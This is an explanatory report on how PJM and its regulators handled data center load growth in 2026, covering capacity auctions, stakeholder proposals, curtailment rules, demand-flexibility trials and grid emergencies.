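In January the board had also asked its staff whether the capacity market still worked. The staff responded on 6 May by publishing a discussion paper that set out three possible directions without recommending one. PJM's chief economist presented it to members two weeks later. His slides, *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf, 2026), begin with two ways in which electricity differs from other goods. Most customers pay a flat rate, so they have no reason to use less when power is scarce. And in a shortage, utilities share the cuts regardless of who arranged enough supply in advance, so a supplier that plans poorly may get the same reliability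 as one that plans well.

PJM created the capacity market to deal with this problem by buying capacity for everyone and dividing the cost. By Graf's account, it worked for nearly 20 years, during which private investors built more than 40 GW of new plants. But the design assumed a plant would take about three years to build. A data center can now connect in two or three years, while a new plant takes at least four and often six or more. The cost of building an efficient gas plant has also roughly doubled.

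Graf argues that high prices, which should attract investors, deter them through a "credibility trap." Many suppliers have no long-term contracts, so their customers feel a price spike at once. When voters complain, politicians press for a cap. Investors then expect more caps and hold back, so the shortage continues and prices stay high. The price cap that followed Shapiro's complaint fits this account well, though equipment shortages and slow permits would have delayed new plants anyway.

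The three directions would change different parts of the system:

| | Main change | Same reliability for all? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized markets | Suppliers must cover most of their demand with long-term contracts before the auction | Yes | 2–4 years |
| Differential reliability | Rules decide whose power PJM and the utilities cut first | Partly | Early cuts for data centers soon; wider versions over several years |
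| Energy market transition | Plants earn more from high energy prices in shortages and less from capacity payments | Yes | About a decade |

Differential reliability matters most for the data center plan. PJM now aims for the same one-day-in-ten-years standard everywhere. Under differential reliability, some customers would have a lower standard than others. The paper considers three ways to divide customers: by when they arrived and whether they brought new supply, by state, and by customer type.

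In a hypothetical example, two states each need 10,000 MW on a hot evening. Suppliers in the first state have secured all of it, but suppliers in the second have secured only 9,000 MW. If the states share the shortage in proportion to their demand, each loses 500 MW. Under differential reliability, the second state would lose the full 1,000 MW. Its customers might still prefer that arrangement if the risk was small and they paid less for capacity.

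Separating customers within a city is harder. When a utility disconnects a neighborhood, it cannot spare a household whose supplier planned ahead. A data center that draws 300 MW is large enough for a utility to disconnect individually, which is a practical reason to cut power to data centers first, whether or not that is fair.

Graf argues that new data centers should lose power before the "legacy customers who built and paid for the shared system". This is not fully convincing, because a family that moves to Ohio next year will not have paid for the system either, and nobody proposes to cut its power first. The better argument is that a few hundred very large customers are arriving faster than anyone can build power plants for them, and they have the money to arrange supply.

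The paper was less neutral about differential reliability than its format suggests. Graf described one application of the idea, connect and manage, as "already underway", and he thought rules on the order of cuts were needed in the near term whichever direction the region chose. The wider versions would need FERC, state regulators and state legislatures to act together. PJM planned to hold workshops through August and make a filing with FERC on the wider reform in 2027.

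### Twenty-four proposals

On 8 April the board opened a fast-track consultation on the backstop purchase. PJM then planned to hold the purchase in March 2027, and FERC's commissioners criticized PJM on 16 April for missing the September 2026 date the White House and governors had asked for, according to Energy Central. On 19 May the board added connect and manage to the consultation because it considered the two issues linked. The more new capacity PJM bought for data centers, the less demand it would have to cut.

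Members voted six weeks later, on 30 June. They considered 24 proposals, 13 on the purchase and 11 on the cuts, according to PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026).

PJM changed its design for the cuts shortly before the vote. An earlier draft relied on PJM's general authority to order utilities to reduce demand in an emergency. In a version dated 18 June, PJM dropped this approach and left the states to handle the cuts.

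The market monitor objected to both versions because utilities would still choose whom to disconnect, and nothing guaranteed that they would choose the data centers without capacity. In *Proposed Limited Curtailment Alternative V2* (2026), Monitoring Analytics accuses PJM of handing the risk to the states without solving this problem. It also argues that data centers need to know the rules in advance, because a company that can't estimate how often it will lose power can't judge how much to pay to avoid the cuts.

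Bowring's firm proposed a stricter system. Every data center not yet operating on 1 June 2026 would have to contract with a new power plant, directly or through a special auction. While it waited for the plant, it could receive power for up to three years, and only if it agreed to reduce its use when told to. It would pay the full price of capacity and receive no payment for the cuts, so that it would have a strong reason to leave the arrangement quickly.

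PJM would order the cuts through "curtailment coordinators", which the firm modeled on the companies that already manage demand response and pass PJM's instructions on to customers. The coordinators would pass each order on to the data centers, and PJM would penalize those that did not comply. If PJM needed only part of the available reduction, it would divide the cut among the data centers in proportion to their size. It could also order cuts outside a declared emergency if they would help with a specific reliability problem.

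This plan had a much clearer chain of command than PJM's. The firm also thought it was legally safer, because load-serving entities would have to impose the conditions on data centers under PJM's wholesale rules. But the three-year limit would have been very hard to meet. A data center that opened in June 2027 would reach it in June 2030. If the company ordered a power plant on opening day and the plant took four to six years, it would be finished one to three years after the limit. The proposal made no exception for late plants. Companies would have had to arrange their supply well before opening, which was probably the intention, but those already building had little time left to do so.

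The winning proposal came from a coalition of members and dealt with the purchase of new capacity. It would have set up a voluntary subscription for those who wanted that capacity. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes it as a voluntary registry that could match large users with new power plants. The proposal was the only one of 24 to receive more than two-thirds of the weighted vote. In November, no proposal had reached half of the possible points.

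A voluntary plan was easier to support because it imposed no costs on anyone who stayed out. PJM had already started something similar on a small scale. On 9 June it began matching large users with companies that wanted to build power plants, hoping they would sign contracts of ten years or more.

None of the 11 proposals on cutting power reached two-thirds support. PJM's members had therefore given the board a clear preference on how to buy new capacity, but no agreed answer on whose power to cut if the purchase was too small or too late.

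### The auction for 2028/2029

On 14 July, while the board was deliberating, PJM announced the results of its next capacity auction. The price again reached the cap, now $325 per MW-day. Including capacity that some utilities had arranged for themselves, PJM had 149,182 MW, 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the problem had not grown much or begun to shrink. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW, but higher forecast demand accounts for only about 1,300 MW of that. Most of the rest came from a change in how PJM rated power plants. The requirement is a 20% reserve expressed in accredited megawatts, so it rises when the average plant's rating rises. The same change raised the supply total, particularly for gas plants. The region's plants and other resources, counted at their full size, would exceed peak demand by 14.7%,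 almost the same margin as in the December auction.

Very little of the supply was new. The auction secured 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, compared with 774 MW in December and nearly 2,700 MW in July 2025. The delivery year was 23 months away, which left little time to build. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW, mainly because plants were closing or converting to gas.

PJM also simulated the auction without the cap, using the same offers. The price in most of the region rose to about $555, and the total value of the capacity rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. The additional $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more. As in December, the cap had little direct effect on the shortfall, although PJM warned that a cap can reduce investment.

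The results were not encouraging for voluntary reductions in demand either. Demand response fell by about 280 MW, to 7,017 MW, even though the price was close to its record. Nobody offered any price-responsive demand, which PJM had promoted in October 2025 as an alternative to compulsory cuts. The lack of offers is limited evidence against the program, because PJM had proposed to loosen the program's rules and the members had not approved its package.

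### The board's decision

On 27 July the board announced its choice in a letter by Paula Conboy, by then its chair. Conboy (2026) wrote that PJM expected new large users to add about 70 GW of demand by 2038, while about 15 GW of generation had closed since 2022. The board's plan had four elements:

1. **Large Load Registry.** PJM would keep a list of large users, with information that the electric distributors would have to provide. It would use the list to improve its forecasts and to run the other parts of the plan.
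2. **Reliability Backstop Procurement.** Beginning in September 2026, PJM would buy new capacity to cover the shortfall from the July auction. It would buy less if data centers or their suppliers had already arranged new capacity of their own.
3. **Interim Resource Adequacy Service.** From June 2027, distributors would have to reduce the demand of new large users without enough new capacity before PJM called on demand response.
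4. **Compensation.** Distributors would have to set up a payment, at a rate approved by FERC, for data centers that demonstrably reduced their use. State authorities would decide which customers paid for it and whether a particular data center could receive it.

The board acknowledged that the coalition's plan had won the members' vote and contained useful ideas. It rejected the plan because a voluntary subscription "would not provide sufficient assurance" that PJM would get enough capacity to cover the shortfall. If subscribers signed up for 3,000 MW, for example, the region would still be more than 3,800 MW short, and nobody would have to buy the rest.

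| | PJM board | Market monitor | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new capacity is bought | PJM buys enough to meet a target | Data centers contract with new plants, directly or through an auction | Those who want capacity subscribe |
| Data centers without new capacity | Face cuts before other customers | Must accept cuts, for at most three years | Not part of the proposal |
| Who directs the cuts | Distributors, on PJM's instruction | Curtailment coordinators, on PJM's instruction | Not part of the proposal |
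| Payment for cuts | Possible, if the state allows it | None | Not part of the proposal |

The board's reasoning was sound but incomplete. The pledge was not binding, and high prices in the July auction had brought in little new supply and no additional demand response. But a fixed target guarantees only that PJM will try to buy a certain amount, and developers still have to offer plants they can finish in time. By overriding the vote, the board also gave up the only plan with broad support among the companies that would have to pay for the capacity or help carry out the cuts.

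Conboy also announced a change that brought back part of the first plan from August 2025. Starting with the auction for 2029/2030, PJM would not buy capacity for additional large users until they had enough new supply to cover their needs. The board wanted to stop these users from raising other customers' capacity bills. In January, Mills had argued that removing data centers from the auction would probably not lower the price, because supply was so tight. Even so, leaving out future growth could keep the shortage in the auction from getting larger.

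The payment for cuts was also new since January. It made the plan somewhat more generous to data centers, which would otherwise have paid the full capacity price for less reliable service. But it also meant that households might help pay data centers to switch off. The board left the states to decide whether households would contribute, and noted that companies could waive the payment in keeping with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. PJM later cited the pledge's promise of new supply to support its filing, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

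The board also changed the plan's name from "connect and manage" to "Interim Resource Adequacy Service". Conboy explained in a footnote that the new name was more accurate because the plan did not deal with how data centers connect to the grid. Other proceedings covered that subject, including the case on large users that FERC had opened in June. The old name suggested that PJM was setting conditions for connection, where the limits of federal authority were already in dispute. The new name described a temporary service for customers who were already connected, although the same data centers would still lose power first. PJM told FERC that it would file the plan around 7 August and filed it on 13 August.

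## 2025 to summer 2026: what trials and emergencies showed about reducing data center demand

PJM's plan assumed that data centers could reduce their demand soon after being told to and keep it down until the shortage ended. Between May 2025 and July 2026, engineers tested this on small groups of AI chips, and PJM nearly ordered it during a heat wave. On 22 July 2026, data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid without being told to, and the sudden loss of demand was itself dangerous.

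A data center can use less grid power by running on its own batteries and generators, slowing or postponing its computing, or moving the work to another site. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) points out that PJM sees only how much power the site draws, so it cannot tell which method the owner has used. But the methods differ in how deep a cut they allow and how long it can last.

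### Batteries and generators

When a data center loses grid power, an electronic switch moves the computers to batteries in less than 17 thousandths of a second, as an engineer explained in Power Magazine. The batteries power the computers while generators start, so no work stops. A site with enough generators can cut its grid demand to zero this way.

The batteries alone are of limited use in a long shortage because they are mainly meant to power the site until the generators take over. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), a modeling study, holds back a fixed emergency reserve based on the site's peak demand and uses only the energy above that reserve to help the grid.

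Most backup generators burn diesel. According to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025), a 2.5 MW generator uses about 50,000 liters in 100 hours of testing, and sites commonly store 10,000 to 50,000 liters for each generator. At that rate the fuel lasts 20 to 100 hours without a delivery.

Pollution is a tighter limit. A 500 MW data center would need 200 generators of that size, not counting spares. Based on the Texas study's figures, they would emit about 2.4 metric tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, per hour. Air-quality rules typically limit backup generators to 200–500 hours a year, depending on the region, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). Routine tests already take 50–150 hours a year. To exceed the limit, owners need a permit for a main power source, which involves closer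 scrutiny.

Some permits also restrict when a generator may run. PJM's demand-response program has a separate category for generators that may operate only after PJM declares a level-two energy emergency (Baker, 2026, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*). PJM wanted to cut new data centers' demand before calling on demand response, so a data center with such a permit might not be allowed to start its generators that early.

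### Slowing or postponing the work

Training an AI model can take weeks, and the software regularly saves its progress, so an operator can pause a job and resume it later. The operator can also lower the power limit on each chip, which slows the work, or give a job fewer chips. Answering users' requests, which the industry calls inference, is harder to postpone. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, cites estimates that training accounts for 30–40% of AI's power use and inference for about 60%.

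The first field test took place in Phoenix in May 2025. Emerald AI, which develops software to reduce data center demand, ran a mix of training and inference on 256 chips in an Oracle data center. The local utilities asked it to reduce power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold that level for three hours, and return to normal without a surge. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) reports that the chips met the target on both test days and that all 33 experiments in the trial succeeded.

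The software sorted jobs into four classes. It was not allowed to slow jobs in the strictest class, but it could slow those in the loosest by up to half for a few hours. The researchers assigned the classes themselves, with advice from industry partners. The trial is good evidence that software can keep to such limits, but it doesn't show how many paying customers would accept them.

Emerald AI ran a harder test in London in December 2025 with the utility National Grid, the research institute EPRI and the data center company Nebius. Over five days, engineers sent 22 requests, some without warning, to 96 newer chips that together drew 130 kilowatts (kW). *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that power fell by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% within about a minute in another. The chips also held reductions of 10–40% for two to ten hours.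 During a long reduction, the most important jobs ran at 98.8% of normal performance, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026).

These results are impressive but very small in scale. The smallest site covered by PJM's plan would draw almost 400 times as much power as the London chips did. Those chips were mostly running fine-tuning, a form of training that is easy to delay. Emerald AI staff also helped write all three accounts.

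The trials did not go beyond a 40% cut. If PJM needed a site to cut nearly all its power use, software could do this only by stopping most of the work and leaving very expensive chips idle. Postponed work also has to be done eventually. A site can catch up overnight after one hot afternoon, but if it normally runs near full capacity, a week of hot afternoons could leave a long backlog.

### Moving the work

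AI inference requests can't be delayed, but they can be sent to another data center. Williams and colleagues tested this with two Oracle data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, which ran the same AI model on 80 chips each. They lowered the power limit in Ashburn over 15 minutes and kept it low for three hours, while software redirected requests to Chicago. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 0.03 seconds, which a user would hardly notice. A testing program generated the requests, although the paper describes them as live traffic.

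Chicago is also on PJM's grid. Sending work there helps when the power lines into northern Virginia are full, but in a PJM-wide shortage it would mostly move demand from one part of PJM to another. To help PJM as a whole, the work would have to go outside PJM, to somewhere like Texas or Georgia.

In a paper described by the University of Chicago, graduate student Chris Dunlap used four years of electricity prices to test whether data centers could move work from a stressed grid to one operating normally. He argues that much of their demand is more flexible than grid planners assume. Prices can show that another region has spare power, but they don't show whether the company has idle chips there, and chips are usually scarcer than power. According to Khanal and colleagues, Meta already spreads training across regions, but it moves the work from day to day to balance its supply of chips, and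 a power shortage requires a much faster response.

### Why few data centers volunteer

Data centers could have joined demand-response programs long ago, but few did. The Nicholas Institute gives several reasons. Operators promise their customers near-constant service and pay penalties when they fail to provide it. Many buildings house several tenants, who would have to agree on how to share the cuts and the payments. The programs have also usually paid too little to justify the trouble.

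A faster grid connection may be a better incentive. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power, a utility in PJM's region, and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids were under strain. Google has cited Duke's research in support of such flexibility, according to the Nicholas Institute. In September 2026 Emerald AI, Google, NVIDIA and others formed an alliance to seek faster connections for data centers that make verifiable promises to reduce demand. The alliance claims that flexible operation could make room for about 100 GW on the existing national grid.

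### How many hours a year

The 100 GW figure resembles the results of the Duke study, which estimated how much new demand existing power plants could serve if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its past seasonal peak. For PJM, the result was about 18 GW if the new users gave up 0.5% of their energy over the year. That equals switching off completely for 44 hours, although most real cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

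Khanal and colleagues note that this method ignores the limits of power lines and the time plants need to start. It also relies on demand records from 2016 to 2024. PJM's peak in July 2026 was higher than any in those years, so growth has probably used up some of the 18 GW.

In *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) examined the cuts hour by hour. Their model divides the country into 16 regions, keeps power plants and batteries as they were in 2024, and adds data centers that run around the clock. It places the data centers where they would need the fewest cuts.

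| New demand nationwide | Average hours with cuts per year | Longest cut in any region | Regions with at least one cut deeper than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 2 | 3 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | 16 | 8 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 146 | 43 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 459 | 137 hours | 15 of 16 |

At 50 GW, data centers would lose less than 0.1% of their energy, but in most regions they would have to give up almost all their grid power for at least an hour. The software trials cut power by far less. To make such a deep cut, a data center would have to run on generators or large batteries, or shut down.

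Companies also don't build data centers where the model would put them. When Johnson and colleagues used announced locations for the 49 GW of growth they expect by 2030, the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, received about 13 GW instead of less than 4 GW. In that scenario, data centers there faced cuts in more than 550 hours a year and lost about 2% of their energy.

Running diesel generators for 550 hours would exceed their typical limits, but most of the cuts would be partial. Two percent of a year's energy equals about 175 hours at full power, so a site that rotated its generators could stay within many permits. The estimate is pessimistic in assuming that nobody builds another power plant before 2030. But the model also leaves out some of the grid's constraints, and the researchers regard its estimates of available room as upper bounds.

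*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) produced much lower figures by modeling a 500 MW data center at six real sites in one PJM utility's territory. The sites relied on their own resources for 40–70 hours a year, with about 32 of those hours due to generation shortages and the rest due to full power lines. In return, they could reach full operation three to five years sooner than under the usual process.

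But the study, which Google funded, assumed that only 20% of the data center's demand was subject to cuts and that the data center would bring new capacity for the rest, which needed guaranteed service. The result is therefore a poor guide to the sites that PJM's plan mainly targeted, which had no new capacity to supply them.

Khanal and colleagues estimated what flexible data centers could save the whole PJM region. They assumed that 30% of data center demand was fixed, 50% could move to another time or place, and 20% could stop almost at once. Under these assumptions, flexibility reduced the cost of the power system by 0.8% in 2028 and by 6% in 2038, and avoided 44 GW of gas plants in 2038. But without a limit on carbon emissions, emissions in 2038 rose by a third because old coal plants ran more in place of the avoided gas plants. The savings depend on the assumed mix, and 70% flexible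 demand is much more than the trials have demonstrated.

### The emergency order of 18 May

The Energy Department first authorized PJM to use data centers' generators during a power shortage for a few days in late January 2026. PJM requested the same authority again on 17 May, when temperatures in the nineties were forecast for Maryland and Virginia.

PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) forecast evening peaks of about 135,000 MW on 18 and 19 May. Those are far below a midsummer peak, but owners often take plants out of service in spring to prepare for summer. PJM expected 40,400 MW to be unavailable and projected less than 5,800 MW of reserves. Data centers that plan only for cuts on the hottest days of July could therefore be unprepared for cuts in May.

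The department agreed the next day. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) set these conditions:

- PJM could order data centers and other large users to run their backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during the stage at which utilities begin rolling blackouts.
- Hospitals, water treatment plants, emergency call centers, military sites and similar facilities were exempt.
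- PJM had to report any use to the department within one day.
- Owners had to follow environmental monitoring and reporting rules as far as they could. PJM had asked the department to override any environmental limits on the generators.
- The order expired at the end of 20 May.

PJM appears not to have used this authority. On 18 May it called on demand response around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area, according to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026), but reports of the heat wave mention no order to switch to backup generators.

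The order came much later in the sequence of emergency steps than the cuts PJM proposed in August would. It also covered existing data centers, but only those with backup power. Because each order lasted only a few days, PJM had to foresee the shortage and apply for an order in time.

### The record peak of 2 July

PJM came closer to using the generators six weeks later. On 2 July 2026 demand reached 162,713 MW, and PJM estimates that without demand response it would have peaked at 168,158 MW, which would have broken the 2006 record. Hanson (2026), writing for the region's reliability organization in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, reported that unplanned outages reached 18,100 MW, compared with the usual 12,800 MW for the season.

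PJM called on demand response across its whole region, giving customers between 30 minutes and two hours to respond. The companies that manage these customers expected reductions of about 6,113 MW on 2 July and 5,037 MW on 3 July. PJM had not yet received the meter data showing the actual reductions.

In the evening, PJM warned large users around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. It never told them to switch. But the next day the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended a similar authorization, noting that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to use it.

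PJM's first call for demand response, on 2 July, lasted eight hours, from 1:30 to 9:30 p.m., and the next day's lasted nine. Data centers might have to reduce demand for similar periods. Batteries that run for two to four hours would not have lasted through either call. The longest London test was long enough to cover either one, but it reduced power use by no more than 40%. A diesel generator running through both calls would have burned about 8,500 liters at the Texas study's rate, less than even a small tank holds.

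### The accident of 22 July

Three weeks later, data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power on a far larger scale than in any trial. At 7:56 a.m., part of a high-voltage line in Ashburn pulled loose. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports Dominion's preliminary finding that the cause was overheating due to badly tightened bolts. The protective equipment worked correctly and disconnected the line within two or three cycles of the alternating current.

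The line then reconnected automatically several times, as designed, in case the problem had cleared, but the fault recurred. Such faults make the voltage dip briefly, and many data centers are set to disconnect from the grid when they detect abnormal voltage. Their equipment transferred 2,970 MW to backup power. This pushed the grid voltage too high, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW disconnected. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW and Dominion at 3,869 MW. Either figure is more than twice the drop in each of the similar events of July 2024 and February 2025, which PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts at about 1,500 MW each.

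PJM's power plants were producing enough that morning to meet demand of about 100,000 MW. When almost 4% of that demand disappeared, the plants were suddenly producing too much, and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 cycles a second. Plants disconnect if the frequency goes too high or too low, so a sudden loss of demand can lead to a shortage of power.

The voltage rose because of equipment that utilities install to raise it on heavily loaded lines, which tend to lose voltage. When the load vanishes, that equipment keeps pushing the voltage up. High voltage can damage machinery and, as the second wave showed, drive more data centers off the grid. Some of Dominion's voltage-raising equipment disconnected automatically, and Dominion's operators switched on other devices to lower the voltage. PJM reduced power plants' output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.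 The data centers returned within half an hour, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

The scheduled reduction on 2 July was larger, at an expected 6,113 MW, but it helped because demand was threatening to exceed supply. PJM had decided when and where it would start, and customers responded in stages, which gave operators time to adjust the plants. An unexpected drop of the same size on a cool morning would have been more dangerous than the one on 22 July.

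The accident showed that data centers could move almost 4 GW to their own power within a couple of minutes, about 29,000 times the load in the London trial. But they did so for only half an hour, and a shortage could last all afternoon. In May, PJM had asked the department to let utilities disconnect data centers from the grid so that they would switch to backup power automatically. If utilities did that to many large sites at once, they could cause the same swings in frequency and voltage as in the accident, so they would need to disconnect the sites in stages while PJM adjusted the power plants. PJM also cannot count on a planned reduction if the same data centers might disconnect or reconnect on their own. In November, PJM asked FERC to require large computing sites to stay connected through routine disturbances.

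## August 2026: who would be cut, when and how

By August 2026 it was clear that data centers could leave the grid within minutes. On 13 August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a rule requiring some of them to do so when a shortage threatened. PJM would tell each local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would choose the customers under its state's rules. PJM could do this only in a year for which it had secured too little capacity, and then only when its operators feared running short of reserves or overloading a critical power line. The rule would exempt data centers already running at full size by June 2027.

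### Which customers count

PJM defined a Large Load as a customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, roughly what 25,000 to 50,000 homes use, at a "single electrical site". The definition does not mention data centers, so a steel mill or chip factory of that size would also count.

The definition refers to a site to stop companies from dividing up a project. Otherwise, a company could build five 40 MW buildings side by side and claim that none of them was large. PJM would add together the demand of all affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius. FERC already uses a one-mile test to decide whether small power plants count as a single plant. The definition leaves out two neighboring 40 MW data centers with different owners, although they put the same strain on the grid as one 80 MW site. PJM said only that it would keep considering this problem.

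In its June case on large users, FERC had suggested a somewhat narrower definition, covering only new commercial or industrial customers that connect at more than 69 kilovolts and are not built next to their own power plant. PJM dropped all of these limits and used a second definition, New Large Load, to set which loads count as new. The second definition matters more because only a New Large Load could face early cuts.

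A New Large Load is a Large Load that enters service after 1 June 2027. The term also covers growth after that date at a site that was previously too small to be a Large Load. The table applies the definitions to hypothetical sites.

| Site | New Large Load? |
|---|---|
| 300 MW data center, opens March 2027 | No, it opens before the deadline |
| 300 MW data center, opens September 2027 | Yes, all 300 MW |
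| 45 MW data center, opens September 2027 | No, it is too small |
| Two 30 MW buildings half a mile apart, same owner, both open September 2027 | Yes, 60 MW together |
| Two 30 MW buildings half a mile apart, unrelated owners | No |
| 40 MW site from 2025 that adds 30 MW in 2028 | Yes, the added 30 MW |
| 300 MW site from 2025 that adds 200 MW in 2028 | Unclear |

The last case could involve a lot of power, because data centers usually fill up over several years and many will open shortly before the deadline. Read literally, the definition covers growth only at sites that were not yet Large Loads, so a developer could open with 60 MW in May 2027, expand to 500 MW by 2030 and never face an early cut. PJM probably did not intend this, since it also wrote that it needed the starting date of "each increment of Large Load", but the owners of such sites would have had good reason to insist on the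 literal reading.

New sites would also be exempt from early cuts if their utility stays out of the capacity auction and secures capacity for all its customers itself, as a few do. PJM reasoned that these customers do not rely on the auction. But it would stop these utilities from serving New Large Loads with more existing capacity than they owned or had under contract before June 2027. Otherwise they could buy existing plants that now sell into the auction, which would worsen the shortage there.

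A site could also avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity or receiving a share of PJM's backstop purchase. The load left after subtracting both is PJM's "Eligible New Large Load Amount", called uncovered load here.

The service had no end date, despite the word "interim" in its name. If PJM secured enough capacity for three years in a row, the rule would go dormant and every New Large Load would become an ordinary customer. If a shortage then returned, the deadline would move. In PJM's example, the region has enough capacity from 2033 to 2036 and falls short in the year that starts in June 2036. Only sites that open after 1 June 2036 would then face early cuts, so a data center that opened in 2028 without any new capacity would be exempt from them.

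### The Large Load Registry

PJM would apply these definitions using the registry its board announced in July. The registry would cover every Large Load in the region, old and new, including those in areas that stay out of the auction.

The load-serving entity that sells a site its electricity would have to report:

- the location, the utility's area and the points where the site connects to the grid
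- peak demand, and the schedule on which it will grow
- the date on which each part enters service
- new capacity tied to the site, and any share of the backstop purchase
- backup generation, with its fuel and any permit limits
- contracts between the site and its supplier, and people to contact

PJM could check these details with the electric distributor, the owner of the transmission lines and the data center. State commissions, utilities, load-serving entities, the market monitor and FERC could see the registry, subject to PJM's confidentiality rules. The public would see only totals, broken down by utility area where possible. PJM planned to give each site a random identifier, so that the owner of a new power plant could link its capacity to a data center without revealing the customer's name.

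Accuracy matters because the registry would determine how much demand PJM could cut. If a 300 MW site with no new capacity reported a peak of 250 MW, its uncovered load would be understated by 50 MW, and part of its utility's share of the cuts would shift to other areas. PJM noted that anyone who gives false information may face penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

The registry was the least controversial part of the plan. In a July poll, 82% of the 66 PJM stakeholders who responded thought registration was necessary if data centers were to pay for the capacity they need. PJM wanted to start the registry on 12 October 2026, almost eight months before any cuts could begin, and told FERC that the commission could approve it separately from the rest of the plan.

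### The yearly maximum

PJM would calculate once a year how much demand it could cut under the rule. It would do so after the last of the follow-up auctions, shortly before the delivery year begins in June. If PJM had secured enough capacity by then, the maximum would be zero, and no data center would face early cuts that year, however hot the summer. If it had not, the calculation would be:

*Regional maximum = the smaller of the capacity shortfall and the region's uncovered load*

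*An area's maximum = regional maximum × (uncovered load in the area ÷ uncovered load in the region)*

This is nearly the same formula as in PJM's first plan of September 2025.

Suppose the region has three utility areas and a shortfall of 1,000 MW.

| Area | Uncovered load | Share of total | Maximum for the year | Share of a 500 MW regional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 MW | 60% | 600 MW | 300 MW |
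| B | 600 MW | 30% | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| C | 200 MW | 10% | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Total | 2,000 MW | 100% | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |

The maximums of 600, 300 and 100 MW come from the filed formula and apply for the whole year, but PJM could ask for less on a given day. The last column assumes that PJM would divide a smaller regional cut in the same proportions. This fits an affidavit submitted with the filing, in which Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, describes such cuts as "pro-rata". PJM could also call on area A alone if the problem was there, but for no more than 600 MW. If the shortfall were 3,000 MW, the regional maximum would be 2,000 MW, because the rule applies only to uncovered load.

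When the capacity shortfall set the limit, the formula would let PJM cut about a fifth more demand than needed to close the gap. Shortfalls are measured in accredited megawatts, so PJM would first divide the figure by the average share of a plant's size that it accredits. PJM's reserve figures imply a share of about 77% for the year that begins in June 2027, so the December auction's shortfall of 6,623 MW would become about 8,600 MW. But PJM needs only 0.926 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so removing about 7,150 MW of demand would close the gap.

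In the first year this would hardly matter, because PJM would have very little uncovered load to cut. The December shortfall is based on expected demand in the summer of 2027, and most of the data centers behind that demand will have opened before the June deadline. In July 2027, PJM could cut power only to sites that had opened in the previous few weeks. The load it could cut would grow as new data centers opened each year. Pilong gave 4,000 MW across the region as an example of how much might be available, but didn't say when.

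This also weakens one of PJM's arguments. PJM told FERC that the rule would apply only when New Large Loads without their own capacity had caused the shortfall. But the formula only compares the capacity PJM has with the capacity it needs, so a shortfall caused by older data centers, or by the closure of several coal plants, would also expose new sites to cuts. PJM's argument gets stronger over time, as sites that opened after the deadline make up more of the demand that PJM cannot cover.

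### The order of steps in an emergency

A utility's maximum only allows PJM to ask for cuts. Pilong wrote that the framework "does not require PJM to reduce affected load whenever an IRAS requirement exists". In the example, Area A could have a maximum of 600 MW all year and never receive an order.

If PJM expected trouble the next day, it could send out an alert so that utilities and data centers had time to prepare. An alert would not cut anyone's power, and PJM could order cuts without one if conditions changed suddenly. On the day itself, its operators would normally go through these steps:

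1. They run the available power plants in order of cost and call on customers who have offered to use less power when prices are high.
2. They stop exports to neighboring grids that have no guarantee of delivery. By this point PJM has declared a level-one energy emergency, the mildest of three levels under national standards. It means that all available resources are in use or committed and PJM is worried about its reserves.
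3. They cut customers who have chosen transmission service without a firm guarantee. PJM was still preparing these services when it filed the plan.
4. They order utilities to reduce demand under the Interim Resource Adequacy Service.
5. They call on paid demand response, beginning with the "pre-emergency" group.
6. At level two, they call on the remaining demand response, ask for further voluntary reductions and order plants to run at their emergency maximum.
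7. As level three approaches or begins, they can have utilities lower the voltage and switch off nonessential equipment in buildings. If the Department of Energy has issued an emergency order, they can also have older data centers switch to backup generators.
8. They order rolling blackouts.

PJM's operators may change the order when events move quickly. If two large plants failed within minutes of each other, the operators might not have time to wait for data centers to respond before taking stronger measures.

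The new step 4 would sit between two groups of customers who get something in return for being cut. Customers on the interim form of transmission service in step 3 do not pay for capacity. Those in step 5 receive capacity payments all year for being ready to reduce their use. A data center in step 4 would pay the full capacity price and would receive money only for the hours when it cut back, if at all.

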